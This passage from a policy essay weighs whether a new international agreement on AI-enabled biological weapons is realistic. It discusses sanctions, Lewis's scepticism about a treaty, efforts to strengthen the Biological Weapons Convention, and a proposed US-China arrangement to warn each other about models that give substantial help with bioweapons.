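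Governments can act on such evidence without a court. The European Union has had a sanctions programme for chemical weapons since 2018, and American law requires sanctions when the president determines that a government has used chemical or biological weapons. Sanctions can freeze an official's money, restrict exports to a laboratory or make foreign companies reluctant to deal with it. They are less likely to sway a government that is already isolated, and an accusation based on secret intelligence may convince only the accuser's allies. Publishing as much of the evidence as possible and letting an independent laboratory test any samples would help.

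### The debate over a new agreement

These weaknesses have led to calls for a new international agreement on AI and biological weapons. The calls grew louder in August 2026, after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria. Lewis considers them unrealistic. He argues that major powers agree to limit weapons only when they share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they must act on it. He thinks China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China might join negotiations mainly to slow its rival down.

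Lewis rejects the UN as the place to begin because he thinks every extra participant makes agreement harder. But a deal without China would be of limited value, and other powers would also want to be involved. Terms covering biology are also difficult to set. Earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs. He also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change this.

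Lewis's last argument is his weakest. He writes that nobody has used biological weapons except in two small attacks, but Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The fear that a disease will spread back to the attacker may deter a government but is much less likely to deter someone who expects to die, and it does not apply to toxins, which are not contagious. AI might also help with some of the operational problems he treats as fixed.

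Supporters of stronger rules can answer that states should not wait for a crisis, because the crisis could be an epidemic. Guterres notes that the BWC has no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told the Working Group that its members had broken a 21-year deadlock in very unfavourable conditions. This is evidence that rival states can still make modest agreements, though it does not prove they can agree on AI.

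The two sides disagree less than the word "unrealistic" suggests. Guterres and Bencini ask states to strengthen the BWC, not to write a separate AI treaty, and Lewis asks what else existing agreements need. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) points out that new mechanisms will matter only if states give them money, expertise and political support.

Lewis is probably right that a comprehensive treaty is out of reach for now. Rivals' willingness to sign a text is not enough reason to accept it, since the Soviet Union joined the BWC and cheated on a huge scale. A narrower agreement would have better prospects. The United States and China could agree to warn each other when tests show that a model, particularly an open-weight one, gives substantial help with biological weapons. Neither would have to reveal its military research or admit inspectors, and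 both would gain time to tighten DNA screening before terrorists learned to use the model.
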